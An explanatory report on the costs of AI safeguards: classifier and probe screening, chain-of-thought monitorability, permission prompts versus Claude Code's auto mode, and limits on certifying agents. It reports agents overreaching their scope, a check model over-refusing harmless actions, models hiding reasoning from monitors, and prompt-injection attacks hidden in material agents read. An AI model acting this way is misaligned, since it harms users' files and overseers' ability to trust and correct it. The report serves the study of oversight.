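The improvement in refusals is less certain. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but this compares an increase in refused conversations with a share of all queries. Cunningham and colleagues also measured a version of the older design on production traffic, where it refused 0.073% of queries, which makes the drop only about 32%. The design immediately before the final system refused 0.036%, slightly less than the final system did.

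Anthropic also calls the refused queries "harmless", but the paper's figure includes every refused query, and some of them presumably did ask for help with weapons. The share of harmless queries refused is therefore probably a little below 0.05% (500 in a million).

### Why a cheap first check saves money

Most of the saving came from checking in two stages. A cheap classifier reads everything and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate and expensive one:

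average cost = cost of first check + share passed on × cost of second check

The first check can have many false alarms because it only flags exchanges for further checking and doesn't refuse them. In Anthropic's final system, it flagged about 5.5% of traffic, but the system refused only 0.05%, so about 99% of flagged exchanges were cleared. A single low-compute classifier that refused everything it flagged would have blocked too many harmless exchanges to be usable.

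Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the two separate classifiers with one that read each answer together with the question. This was more accurate but used 50% more compute than the old system. They then updated this classifier and put another in front of it that used a third as much compute and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per check, the pair uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. Together with other improvements, this reduced the system's compute by a factor of 5.4. The updated classifier alone accounted for a factor of three, so staging contributed only part of the reduction.

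In the two-stage system, the first check used 77% of the compute because it had to read everything, so the next step was to reduce that compute to almost nothing.

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, had already shown how to screen requests for dangerous content by reusing a model's own computation. As a model processes a request, it computes internal values called activations, which usually reflect whether the content is dangerous. A probe multiplies these values by learned weights and adds the results to give a score. This takes little extra computation because the model has already produced the activations.

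The researchers compared probes with separate classifiers of several sizes. The best low-compute probe detected harmful requests better than a classifier that used 2% as much computing as the main model, but not as well as one that used 9%. Retraining a copy of the model's final layer worked better than the probe and slightly outperformed a classifier that used 25%. Retraining more layers brought no clear improvement. The researchers assumed that the probe used 0.1% as much computing as the main model and the extra layer 4.25%, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential.

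Neither method changes the main model's answers, so neither causes the losses that Huang and colleagues measured. A probe resembles the shutdown function on a gas tank, which measures the process without changing it. A probe also adds little delay, because it can score the text while the model is still generating it.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used a probe as the first check in their production system. If the first check needs almost no computation and passes on 5.5% of traffic, total computation falls from 0.43 units to about 0.055, or about an eighth, which matches the reduction they reported. In their example using Google's Gemma models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations for each token (a word or part of a word), while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

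The probe also improved accuracy. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines the probe's score with the classifier's. This worked better than either score alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers, because the probe's scores overlapped less with the classifier's. Experiments on redundant AI judges suggest that a second model of the same kind adds little for the computation it requires. The probe, a different kind of check, added more and required almost no extra computation.

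The 1% figure excludes some costs. A probe reads the activations of one model, so the developer has to train and test it again for each new model. Anthropic's testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. At $50 an hour, their labour would have cost about $87,000. That is small for a large AI company, but it would recur with every major release.

The 1% also depends on how rarely the second check runs. Few people ask Claude about anything resembling weapons of mass destruction. A check on an agent that edits files and spends money might flag far more of its actions. If the second check uses 25% as much computing as the model and the first uses none, sending 5.5% of actions to the second check adds 1.4% to the model's computing, while sending 40% adds 10%.

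### The monitorability tax

A developer can also use more computing to make a model easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes tests of how well a monitor can work out what a model is doing, such as whether it has cheated on a task. In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they could read the model's written reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers. Longer reasoning generally helped them further.

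OpenAI then trained a series of models, the largest with about 100 times as much initial training as the smallest. It compared their monitorability at equal scores on mathematics, science and coding tests. A large model can do more of its reasoning in its activations, where the monitor can't read it. A smaller model can often reach the same score by writing out more reasoning, which makes it easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing this takes a "monitorability tax".

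OpenAI also uses the term for a loss of capability. A developer can keep computing constant by running the smaller model and accepting lower scores, instead of using more computing to keep capability equal. OpenAI described this loss as small. Its chart marks multiples of computing for individual examples, but OpenAI gave no overall percentage to compare with the 1% for classifiers.

The size of the tax depends on the computing used, which is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with 100 billion parameters solves a problem in 1,000 tokens. A model with 20 billion parameters would use 60% more computing if it needed 8,000 tokens. If it needed only 4,000, it would use 20% less, and the tax would be negative. With 8,000 tokens, the user would also wait 2.7 times as long, even if the smaller model wrote each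 token three times as fast. OpenAI's comparison left out waiting time.

The result is also less certain than a measurement of a finished product would be. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the pattern well. The balance could also differ on tasks unlike mathematics, science and coding.

Generating extra reasoning only when the monitor needs it may take less computing. OpenAI found that a model was easier to monitor when it was asked follow-up questions about what it had done and the monitor read its reasoning about them. The developer could reserve these questions for suspicious cases, which would reduce computing in the same way as a two-stage classifier. If follow-up questions doubled the computing for a task but only 5% of tasks needed them, the average overhead would be 5%. The results were preliminary, and reading only the model's answers helped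 less than reading its reasoning.

### Will longer reasoning keep working?

In 2025 OpenAI found that two of its largest reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn from rewards for success, hadn't made the models' reasoning much harder to monitor. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better initial training and some design changes help models solve problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also give a model more control over what its reasoning contains. OpenAI called these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they grow.

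Tests of newer models give similar results. OpenAI acknowledges in its report on the Astra model, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release, found that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

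These trends could raise or lower the monitorability tax. Switching to a smaller model will gain more monitorability for the same extra computing if only the largest models become hard to monitor, but less if new training methods also make small models' reasoning less informative. At the limit of what AI can do, smaller models may be unable to match the largest one however long they reason. The developer would then have to give up some capability or accept a model that is harder to monitor.

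*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for putting as much information as possible about its eventual output into its reasoning. The method largely restored monitorability in models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative. If it also works on ordinary leading models, developers could do extra training once for each new model instead of using extra computation on every task.

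## Human approval and automated checks in coding agents

A permission prompt uses hardly any computing and doesn't make a model less capable, but it takes up the user's attention, and users can often switch it off. Their responses are unusually well documented for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits a programmer's files and runs commands on their computer. Until August 2026, it normally prompted the user before each of these actions. Many users approved without reading or turned the prompts off. Anthropic responded by handing most of the decisions to an automated check, which it calls auto mode.

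### How users avoid permission prompts

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93% and attributed the rate to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying attention to what they approve.

Many users turned off some or all approval requests. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without approval. Many of these rules exempted any command that runs a Python program, which in practice exempts almost everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed. German factory workers bypassed machine guards for much the same reason.

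*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar habits among OpenAI's own staff. A sizable minority let the company's coding agent, Codex, run any command that began with "python". One person had given Codex standing permission to start another copy of itself with no restrictions.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and damaged files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking first. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. A few reports fell into both groups. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. The sample includes only cases where something went wrong, so it can't show how often automatic approval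 causes harm.

The 97% approval rate among Claude Code's users is weaker evidence of inattention than it seems, because if 99% of proposed commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 99%. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, Codex's automated check approved 713 of 720 requests, a higher rate than Claude Code's users. Those users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do read some requests, though a programmer may reject a plan because they want a different design rather than because they see a danger.

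*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence. In its survey, 203 developers reported how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. About 64% often did so for at least one type, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code. The 65 who worked on safety-critical systems approved actions without close review more often than the others for six of the seven types. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either, since 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't.

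The sample wasn't representative, and people may misremember their own habits. But the results suggest that training developers about the dangers would achieve little. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise concluded that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

### Three tiers of actions

Claude Code's auto mode concentrates its checks on the actions that could do the most harm, much as an integrity level applies only to the function that needs it. It runs harmless actions, such as reading and searching files, without a check, along with anything that a user's narrower rules allow. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project, because programmers normally keep earlier versions and can undo the edits. A classifier allows or blocks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes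 outside the project. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as those for Python, that would let commands skip the classifier.

Like Anthropic's staged screening of conversations, the classifier gives a quick yes or no and reasons at length only about what it has flagged. Anthropic published these error rates for the version it launched in March 2026:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
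|---|---|---|---|
| Quick stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. A false alarm causes little disruption, because the classifier gives the agent a reason for the block and the agent usually tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

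The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. It therefore leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which the classifier may be worse at catching.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

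Some of these judgments are harder because the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands, not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This restriction prevents the agent's explanations and hostile instructions on web pages from influencing the classifier's decisions. But if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't look up whose job that is.

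### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Anthropic then ran the same commands past auto mode. Anthropic published the totals and the two disagreements, and the other cells follow by subtraction:

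| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check stopped 89%. Using both would have stopped 89.6%, so asking a person about every command as well would have added only about half a percentage point of protection while taking up just as much of that person's attention. People caught only 5% of the dangerous commands that the check missed, compared with 13.6% of all the dangerous commands, so even a human and an AI model seem to share some blind spots.

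Human testers also caught the dangerous command less often as prompts accumulated, from about 17% of the time early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who clicked through quickly may have reached 50 prompts sooner and would have missed the command even early in the session.

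Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, avoided this problem by following the same 400 reviewers over time, each of whom had handled at least ten pull requests from coding agents. The reviewers approved 27.9% of the pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, and wrote 22% fewer comments. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. Yu and colleagues thought habituation was the most likely cause, because reviewers who had only come to trust the agents would still inspect the code as closely. However, the agents received updates during the study, and if these improved the code, careful reviewers would also have had less to comment on.

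The tester study probably exaggerates the check's advantage. The testers were not risking their own code. The command was clearly dangerous, so the check could catch it without any information about what the tester wanted. Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate for the study, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic was also studying its own product, which is more attractive to customers if it interrupts them less.

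In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people did much better. The 113 participants, none from the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the task.

| | Overreaching actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
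|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model passes safe actions and refers the rest | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Person writes rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

People saw few prompts, all in plain language, which may explain why they blocked more than four times the share that Anthropic's testers did. They may also have understood the stakes better, since almost anyone can imagine an agent reading their messages. Even so, the model referred all seven overreaching actions to its users, and they approved them 46% of the time. Cutting the number of prompts by 44% reduced the time spent by only 16%, partly because the model had removed the easy decisions.

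Writing rules in advance worked worst because people mostly put off deciding. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Some of those approvals were reasonable. For example, most participants in every group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, a call Yan had counted as overreach because nobody had requested it.

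### When the check doesn't know what the user wants

The least favorable results for automated checks come from Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as deleting old files or cancelling jobs, using requests that deliberately left the limits unclear. For example, a user might ask an agent to remove stale files without mentioning that some belong to a colleague.

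In these runs, Claude Code's check approved 54% of the actions that exceeded the intended scope, Qwen Code's approved 80% and Codex's approved 93%. The researchers then submitted the same actions again, with and without a sentence stating what the agent could touch:

| | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With scope stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With scope stated |
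|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's figure is based on only 24 out-of-scope actions, and its check gave inconsistent results. With the original requests, the check approved 13 of the 24 in the live run, then 10 and 16 when the researchers repeated the decisions.

This result and the 89% from the tester study can both be right because the studies tested different kinds of mistakes. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output, so the check had no access to those rules. The tester study used commands that would be dangerous for almost any user. Real mistakes presumably include both kinds, and neither study shows in what proportion. People reviewing their own agents have an advantage in judging out-of-scope actions because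 they know what they meant, but only if they read the prompt.

Using a more capable model didn't solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues ran Claude Code's check with Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24. But the model refused to answer in the slower stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 harmless actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Once the checks had clear scope rules, adding tool output cut the share of out-of-scope job cancellations they missed from 60% to 4% across ten model settings. Anthropic had found that adding both tool output and the agent's own explanations made its classifier worse, and it withholds the output partly to keep out hostile instructions. A developer might reduce misses and still keep out hostile instructions by giving the check a few verified facts, such as who owns a job, instead of the raw output.

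When the researchers repeated the 128 tasks with the extra sentence stating the scope, none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action, and Claude Code reached the correct final result on 94% of tasks, up from 25%. That looks like a negative alignment tax, because the sentence made the agent both safer and more useful. But the researchers took the sentences from the benchmark's answer key. Real users would have to work out the limits themselves, and would sometimes get them wrong.

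The tiers leave another gap because edits inside the project skip the classifier. In an earlier stress test of auto mode, summarised in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, these edits made up 36.8% of the actions that changed anything. Agents often made them when the command-line tool they expected was missing. The edits may be reversible on the programmer's computer, but a changed configuration file can have effects elsewhere before anyone undoes the edit.

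Anthropic's evidence on deliberate attacks is stronger. The testing firm Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that the agents read, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even with no permission checks, so the models, rather than the check, provided nearly all the protection. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 19% with full access and 5.8% with Codex's automated review.

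The developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that the automated check is better than constant approvals but wanted independent confirmation of the results on attacks. He described a malicious software package that poses as a routine step in running a project's tests, and couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop it.

### From option to default

Auto mode went from an optional preview to the normal way of using Claude Code in about five months:

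| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| March | Optional preview on the Team plan, with a possible small effect on cost and waiting time |
| 7 August | Anthropic stops charging Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscribers for the check's computing |
| 14 August | Default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 22 October | Anthropic announces that auto mode will become the default in most Claude apps on those three plans the following week |

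Hall (2026), in *PSA*, confirmed the August switch on the day it happened. At that point, Enterprise customers and programmers who pay by usage could still choose. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, auto mode is the default in newer versions for terminal sessions and VS Code on every plan.

These changes removed two reasons for avoiding the safeguard, because subscribers no longer had to find it in the settings or use up their allowance on it. Anthropic now pays for the computing and describes the amount only as a small number of extra tokens per action. Codex users can see their automated reviews in a usage dashboard, and one wrote on OpenAI's forum, in *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, that the reviews accounted for far more turns than the models the team had chosen. The post shows how a visible charge can make a customer look for a way to turn the reviews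 off. It doesn't show that the reviews cost more than the chosen models, since a review may be much shorter than an ordinary turn.

Anthropic also reported that Team and Enterprise customers who had adopted auto mode shipped about 25% more pull requests. If auto mode caused the whole difference, users who approve actions manually would be shipping 20% fewer pull requests than they could with auto mode. But these customers chose auto mode, so they may already have been heavier users or had more of the long, routine tasks that suit it. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure their size or quality. Anthropic could run a better test by comparing how output changed on the plans that switched on 14 August with how it changed on Enterprise, where auto mode was still optional.

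Self-selection also affects Anthropic's comparison of real harm. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes work by hand, so the manual sessions may have included more of that work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If they flagged harmless sessions more often in auto mode, the auto mode percentage would be lower even if harm was equally common.

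At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, which Anthropic called evidence that the check was working. False alarms alone could produce that figure, because at a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

OpenAI took a similar route with Codex but relies more on a sandbox, which limits the files and networks the agent can reach. In OpenAI's internal snapshot, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The automated reviewer handled the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found another way in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

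Trębacz and colleagues reported that the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach and approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. The second figure shows that the check rarely gets in the way, but not that its approvals are right, because some of those users were presumably approving out of habit. They warned that the reviewer can't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox.

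### Which decisions still go to people

Anthropic's advice has loosened along with the default. In March, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. By August, the company was asking people to review only high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a business runs on. Some users also limit manual approval to certain tasks. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, uses auto mode for all coding but returns to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's work.

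This division makes sense only if people pay more attention to the prompts that remain. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests they might, since plans arrive less often than commands and are easier to understand. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when their instructions were ambiguous.

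Asking people to clarify ambiguous instructions is probably a better use of their time than asking them to approve individual commands. Automated checks already detect most obviously dangerous commands, but they can't enforce a limit that the user never mentioned. Asking at the start of a task whose files the agent may delete could prevent mistakes that dozens of later approval prompts would miss. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how often an agent would have to ask, and if it asked too often, users would presumably start clicking through those questions too.

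## What certifying an AI system would require and what compliance costs

None of 720 hidden attacks succeeded in tests of Claude Code's auto mode, so we can be 95% confident that such attacks succeed less than about once in 240 attempts. The limits for SIL 4 functions and for catastrophic failures in airliners are far stricter. Testing alone can't show that a complex system meets them, and it shows even less about an AI agent. Engineers therefore also write safety arguments, or put a simple mechanism around the part whose safety they can't demonstrate. The EU's AI Act mostly requires documentation and oversight, and people have disputed its cost since 2021.

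### How much testing a low failure rate takes

If a system has probability p of failing each independent trial, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np). When np is 3, that chance is about 5%. A tester therefore needs 3/p trials without a failure to say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, or 4.6/p for 99% confidence. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the numbers for each integrity level. The last row of the table applies the same rule to aviation.

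| Requirement | Highest failure rate | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 2, on demand | 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| SIL 3, on demand | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| SIL 4, on demand | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| SIL 4, continuous use | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million hours | 460 million hours |
| Catastrophic failure, airliner | 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion hours | 4.6 billion hours |

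Three billion hours is about 340,000 years. If one trial fails, the tester needs 4.7/p trials in total for 95% confidence, over 50% more than if none fail.

Running many copies at once doesn't shorten the testing time enough. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* uses a somewhat stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. It calculates that 10,000 copies of a system that just met this target would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure among them. Fixing bugs along the way doesn't help much either. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend had continued, reaching the target would have required 23 fixes, and the 23rd bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

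Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different argument. If all we know about a program is that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. They also calculated that if all we know about a firm's methods is that they have produced ten sufficiently dependable systems out of ten, the chance that the next one is good enough is 11 in 12. Combining the program's operating record with the firm's record gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

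*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) explains that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much evidence anyone can afford to collect. Many readers had thought Littlewood and Strigini set a fixed limit. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the main doubt was then whether testers could trust the simulator and the program that checked the results.

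AI agents are in much the same position. If each test task cost $1 (an invented figure), 3,000 trials would cost $3,000, and the 3 million trials needed for a rate of one in a million would cost $3 million, which a large AI company could afford. It would be harder to establish what those trials prove.

### Why clean tests show less about agents

The 3/p rule holds only if future inputs come from exactly the same distribution as the test inputs, the failure rate stays constant, each trial starts afresh, and the testers notice every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a firm that wants to use an operating system in a new application after it has run for about 100 million hours without failure, roughly three times what SIL 3 requires. That record doesn't establish SIL 3, because the new application will send the operating system different sequences of inputs. One of them might switch it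 into a maintenance mode that never came up in the old application.

Agents meet none of these conditions. Users keep giving them new kinds of tasks, and an agent may carry notes or altered files from one task into the next. Failures are also easy to miss. If graders notice only half of them, 3,000 trials with no recorded failures support a failure rate below 1 in 500, not 1 in 1,000.

Attackers make this problem harder because they choose the inputs. An instruction that would trigger a harmful action might turn up once in 10 million ordinary tasks, so 3,000 random tests would almost certainly miss it. An attacker who finds it can send it every time. The failure rate then depends on how hard people are trying to cause failures, which a sample of ordinary use can't measure.

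Frequent updates limit how much evidence can build up. A million copies of an agent, running around the clock, would accumulate 3 billion hours in about four months. But the developer might replace the model by then, and most of those hours would come from customer use after the decision to deploy. Even a bug fix makes the earlier hours weaker evidence. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a bad fix can make software less reliable by an unlimited amount, so gaining confidence from testing requires another long run of the fixed software.

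The best recent measurements of agents aren't designed to establish very low failure rates. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released over about two years on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 simulated airline customer service tasks. It ran each task five times, then again with reworded instructions, broken tools or altered data formats. Its 12 measures cover whether an agent behaves consistently, copes with changes, predicts its own failures, and avoids serious harm.

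One of these measures shows how reliability differs from accuracy. If an agent succeeds on a share s of its attempts at a task, its consistency is (2s − 1)². An agent that succeeds on all five attempts scores 1, and so does an agent that fails all five. An agent that succeeds on four of the five scores only 0.36, because the user can't tell which attempt will go wrong.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the general tasks. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models broke rules much less often in the customer service tests, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

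The reliability score deliberately leaves out accuracy, so an agent that completes far more of its tasks than its predecessor can have nearly the same score. These results therefore don't mean that agents fail as often as they did two years ago. The newest models in the study were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and later ones may do better.

The tests were also far too small for certification. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 trials, so even a perfect record would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 2.3%. Repeated runs of one task aren't independent samples of what customers might ask, and counting each task once raises that bound to about 12%. Rabanser and colleagues also left out deliberate attacks. They proposed that companies set minimum scores before giving an agent more autonomy and repeat the tests as its environment changes. This is a sensible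 way to screen out bad agents, but passing wouldn't show that an agent is safe enough to work alone.

### Making the case for safety

Safety engineers have never relied on testing alone. According to the paper *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validation at SIL 4 but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. In many industries, engineers combine testing with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965.

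A safety case begins with a specific claim because, as the National Academies observed, no system is dependable in every respect. For an AI agent, the claim might be that it will not permanently delete customer records. The developer would then have to argue that it has identified every way to delete a record, that access controls block each one, and that staff can restore the record from a backup if a deletion still occurs. Each part of the argument needs its own evidence, and a reviewer can challenge each separately.

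*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) compares this approach with the safety frameworks of AI companies and governments. It divides conventional safety engineering into eight steps, from describing the environment and finding the hazards to checking the finished system and writing the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the failures behind modern aircraft crashes to the software's requirements, as on the 737 MAX, where nobody dealt properly with a single faulty sensor. They say no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to check the software against its requirements.

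Both ends of this process are difficult for AI. Nobody understands a trained model well enough to check it against a specification in the usual way, and the developer of a general-purpose model can't list the hazards because it doesn't know where customers will use the model. Bloomfield and Rushby concluded that random testing and attacks by hired testers give "very low confidence". They compared fixing problems by adjusting the same model to a fox guarding the henhouse. They wanted safety cases to record every serious doubt about the argument and the reason for dismissing it or accepting the risk.

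Several AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute have since taken up safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think that much of this work uses the term without following the method. They object mainly that it concentrates on the decision to deploy. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in testing. They also found a published example in which test evidence directly supported the claim that a system posed no risk of new cyberattacks. A sound case would need an argument connecting the two, for instance that the tests covered what real attackers could do with the model.

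Other critics reject safety cases for AI more broadly. Feakins and colleagues cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues objected that evaluators could stop testing once they had confirmed one convincing argument. Feakins and colleagues reply that both objections describe bad safety cases. For a good one, developers collect evidence throughout development and keep the case under review until the system is retired. That fairly describes the ideal, but safety engineers have names for the bad kind, "paper safety" and "shelf-ware", which suggests that it is not rare.

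The frontier AI work also has a partial defence. Clymer and colleagues deliberately limited one of its founding papers to deployment, and noted that developers could adapt the method to training decisions. The comparison with aircraft may also overstate what development records can show about AI. An engineer who thickens a wing spar can calculate the effect, while an AI developer who changes the training data has to test the model to find out what happened. Records of careful development are therefore probably weaker evidence for AI than for aircraft, and the argument has to rely more on tests.

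Standards offer less help so far. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents for power grids, vehicles and robots, supercomputers, and communication networks. It finds similar gaps in all four fields, including a lack of standard tests and inadequate human oversight. It calls for graded certification like that used in aviation and the car industry. The closest existing model may be ISO 21448, a car standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation. Engineers define the conditions in which the system may operate, then design it to detect when it has left them and switch to a safe fallback.

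A company could define these conditions for a customer service agent as refunds under $100 on orders from the past year. Software can easily check the amount and the date, but it is much harder to check whether a customer's story is the kind the agent can judge.

### Bounding an AI system with a simpler one

A company may not need to certify the AI system if it can certify something simpler that limits what the system can do. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a mechanism a guard. For example, a few measurements of temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity are enough to show when to shut down a nuclear reactor, so its protection system doesn't need detailed information about the core.

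A guard in the payment software can limit an agent that pays invoices to ten payments a day of at most $500 each. If the agent has no other way to pay and can't change the limits, it can't lose more than $5,000 a day, however badly it behaves. This guarantee doesn't depend on the agent's failure rate, so it still holds if the model is replaced or an attacker takes complete control of the agent.

Some actions are too harmful to allow even once, so the guard has to block them every time. Here it helps to ask how likely the guard is to be perfect. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that proofs and careful development are evidence that a program has no faults at all, not evidence for any particular failure rate. Suppose that an assessor is 99% sure that a short, formally proved guard is perfect, and that the agent attempts a forbidden action in 1 task in 1,000. Even if an imperfect guard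 never worked, the assessor should put the chance of a forbidden action at no more than 1 in 100,000 per task:

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

This calculation doesn't assume that the guard and the agent fail on different inputs, an assumption that invalidates many estimates for redundant software. It does need a credible failure rate for the agent, but testing can establish a rate of 1 in 1,000, at least for ordinary use. If an attacker can make the agent attempt the action every time, the company can rely only on the guard's 99%.

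A second AI model is a weaker guard. Bloomfield and Rushby expect a different backup system to make the whole safer, but think it adds less confidence because nobody can say how much safer. Simple guards can give strong assurance about an amount or a file location, but they miss other problems. The invoice guard, for example, would pass a $400 payment to a fraudster. Simple guards also block legitimate work, such as an $800 invoice, which a person then has to handle.

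### Where the 17% and the €400,000 come from

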